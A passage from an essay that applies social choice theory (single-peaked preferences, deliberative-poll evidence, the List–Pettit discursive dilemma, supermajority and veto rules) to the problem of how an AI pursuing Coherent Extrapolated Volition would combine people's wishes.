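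The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral objection to comparing people by range scaling, which puts everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0 and so might seem to provide both levels and units. It is not obviously fair to treat someone who is content with cheap food as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies, just because each has their favourite meal. Measuring people's shares of resources avoids some of this unfairness. Yudkowsky's 2013 idea of an auction with equal budgets would too, because the person who needs caviar would have to pay for it themselves.

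Nash's solution falls outside the table, because it also uses each person's zero, the disagreement point.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

If extrapolation brought people's wishes closer together, fewer combinations of rankings could arise. Economists call such a limit a *restricted domain*. The best-known example is *single-peaked* preferences, which Duncan Black studied in 1948, before Arrow's theorem. As with the thermostat, the options lie along a line, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

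Suppose the town has chosen a clinic and only has to decide its size. Ana ranks small first, then medium, then large. Ben has the opposite ranking. Chandra ranks medium first, then large, then small. Medium beats each of the others by two votes to one, and large beats small by the same margin, so majority voting gives a consistent ranking even though each voter has a different favourite. Black proved that, with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

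Under Black's result, majority voting works even when people disagree completely about what to do, as long as they all see the choice as a matter of more or less of the same thing. CEV relies on agreement about what to do, which is harder to find. Yudkowsky could have used Black's result by asking whether extrapolation would at least lead people to place their options on the same line, and having the AI choose the middle position if it did.

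*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion has this effect on real people, using nine deliberative polls that covered thirteen issues. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts with competing views, and then answer the original questions again.

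List and colleagues looked for the line that fitted the most participants, and measured the share whose rankings fitted it. For the clinic, the park and housing, the share is two-thirds, because any line fits only two of the three residents. This is the lowest possible share with three options if nobody is indifferent between any of them. The minimum falls to one-third with four options and two-fifteenths with five. Cycles become less likely as the share rises.

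| | Average change in the share |
|---|---|
| All 13 issues | +0.101 |
| The 10 less prominent issues | +0.134 |
| The 3 most prominent issues | −0.006 |
| Participants who knew more afterwards | +0.147 |
| Participants who knew less afterwards | +0.052 |

(The last two rows cover only the ten issues for which there were enough factual questions to compare participants.)

The share rose most, from 0.515 to 0.803, on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. Some groups there discussed this question before the future of the local airport, and others discussed it after. The rise on tax came mostly while each group was discussing tax, which suggests that the discussion caused it.

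Agreement on a favourite option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Before one poll for a Texas electricity company, 112 of the 156 people who named a favourite policy chose energy conservation. Afterwards only 79 of 225 did, and 69 preferred new coal plants. Yet the share whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 0.374 to 0.496. List and colleagues wrote that participants tended to "agree about what they are disagreeing about".

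This is a problem for CEV, because an AI that looked for shared wishes would have found fewer after the discussion than before. An AI that looked for a shared line would have done better, but it might have reached a different decision than before, because the option that could beat all the others changed on eight of the thirteen issues.

The evidence is weakest for prominent issues, where CEV would most need it. People had presumably already thought about the three prominent issues, which were the airport, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state, and a weekend of discussion left the share almost unchanged. That small overall change combines a rise of 0.081 among participants who knew more afterwards with a fall of 0.106 among those who knew less. This fits Yudkowsky's hope that knowing more would help, but List and colleagues judged knowledge from between five and twelve factual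 questions, and the better-informed participants probably differed from the others in many ways.

None of the polls offered more than five options, and each took place within one country. An AI that could reshape the world would have many options that differ in many ways, and people might disagree about which difference matters. If Ana thinks mainly about health and Ben about who can afford to live in the town, they may never order the clinic, the park and housing along the same line.

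### When majorities contradict themselves

What people want depends on their beliefs and principles, and an AI may have to combine all three. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit studied groups that must answer several linked questions. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each supports the sacrifice only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and they could all bear the loss.

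| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second employee | no | yes | yes | no |
| Third employee | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three reject the sacrifice, although a majority accepts each of the reasons that would together justify it. They keep the rise if they vote on the sacrifice itself, but give it up if they vote on the reasons and act accordingly. If they adopt the majority's answer to every question, they contradict themselves.

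List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent individual views, treats people alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question. Its collective answers will sometimes be inconsistent, leave a question unanswered, or omit something that follows from them.

The same thing could happen in Yudkowsky's example of whether to make chimpanzees citizens. Suppose a majority believes that chimpanzees have a sense of fairness, and another majority believes that anyone with a sense of fairness should be a citizen. If few people hold both views, most people will oppose citizenship for chimpanzees. An AI that combined people's beliefs and principles would then make chimpanzees citizens, while one that combined their final decisions would not. Yudkowsky didn't specify which of these the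 AI should combine.

Muehlhauser assumed that extrapolated people would agree on every fact. That would remove the conflict in this example, but a similar conflict can arise from principles alone. People may disagree about whether every creature that can suffer deserves protection, and about whether every creature that deserves protection should have a vote. A majority could accept each principle, yet a majority could also reject what follows from them, that every creature that can suffer should have a vote.

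List and Pettit describe several ways a group can deal with contradictions in its judgments. It can give one person the authority to settle them, or it can decide some questions first and let the answers determine the rest, as the employees do if they vote only on the reasons. But people may disagree about which questions should come first. One employee might start from the judgment that the sacrifice is too much to ask and conclude that one of the reasons must be wrong.

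Yudkowsky used a similar ordering for a single person. In his essay, the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire to count before it asks what his extrapolated volition is. The essay has no rule for people who would order these questions differently.

Another way to avoid the contradictions is to restrict the domain, as Black did. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that they disappear if the people can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its answers are as consistent as that person's.

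Goertzel came closest to this subject in 2010, when he proposed that an AI look for a consistent set of goals and beliefs as similar as possible to people's own. One way to apply this to the employees is to count how many of each person's answers differ from those in a consistent set. Accepting all three reasons and the sacrifice differs from each employee's answers on two questions, for a total of six differences. Adopting any one employee's answers makes only four, and no consistent set makes fewer. The AI would therefore reject the sacrifice, but the three employees' answers would tie, so the count wouldn't determine whose reasons to adopt. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the method doesn't settle each question separately.

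The LessWrong post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* discusses what List and Pettit's result means for panels of experts, but no early alignment proposal seems to have used the result.

### Supermajorities and vetoes

A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. Suppose there are *k* linked questions, and the AI adopts an answer only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of people share it. Fewer than 1/*k* of people then disagree with each adopted answer, so the people who disagree with at least one are fewer than the whole group. At least one person therefore accepts every adopted answer, and the AI's answers are consistent if that person's are.

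For the employees' four questions, the threshold is more than three-quarters of the people, which in a group of three means all of them. The AI would reject the sacrifice and take no position on the reasons.

The formula also explains why 99% agreement didn't prevent a cycle in the earlier example of 100 people ranking 100 options. That cycle had 100 comparisons, so ruling it out would have required *more* than 99% agreement.

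Yudkowsky independently reached a similar idea in 2004, when he proposed that coherence should be easier to counter than to create, because predictions about people's wishes could be wrong. Supermajority rules provide a second reason for caution, which would apply even if the predictions were perfect.

Guaranteeing consistency across ten linked questions requires more than 90% agreement, and across a thousand, more than 99.9%, so an AI that had to settle everything about the future would need nearly everyone to agree. A lower threshold may still work well in practice, because most sets of opinions don't produce the worst case. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on broad agreement will usually be in "a state of suspended animation". Yudkowsky made his own rules optional because of a similar worry.

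At the extreme, everybody has a veto, as in the fairest of the rules that Gibbard studied. When people disagree, that rule treats the options as equally good, while another version leaves them unranked. The difference matters because treating them as equally good can lead the AI to do something that nobody wants.

Suppose Ana ranks the clinic first, the park second and housing third, while Dev ranks housing first, the clinic second and the park third. Both prefer the clinic to the park, but they disagree about how housing compares with either, so the AI treats housing as equal to each. If it has planned a clinic, it may switch to housing and then to the park, which both Ana and Dev like less than the clinic. Eckersley's machine could go wrong in the same way when it was unsure how to rank populations. An AI that leaves such pairs unranked avoids this only if it also treats the lack of a ranking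 as a reason to keep its current plan, which gives an advantage to whoever chose that plan.
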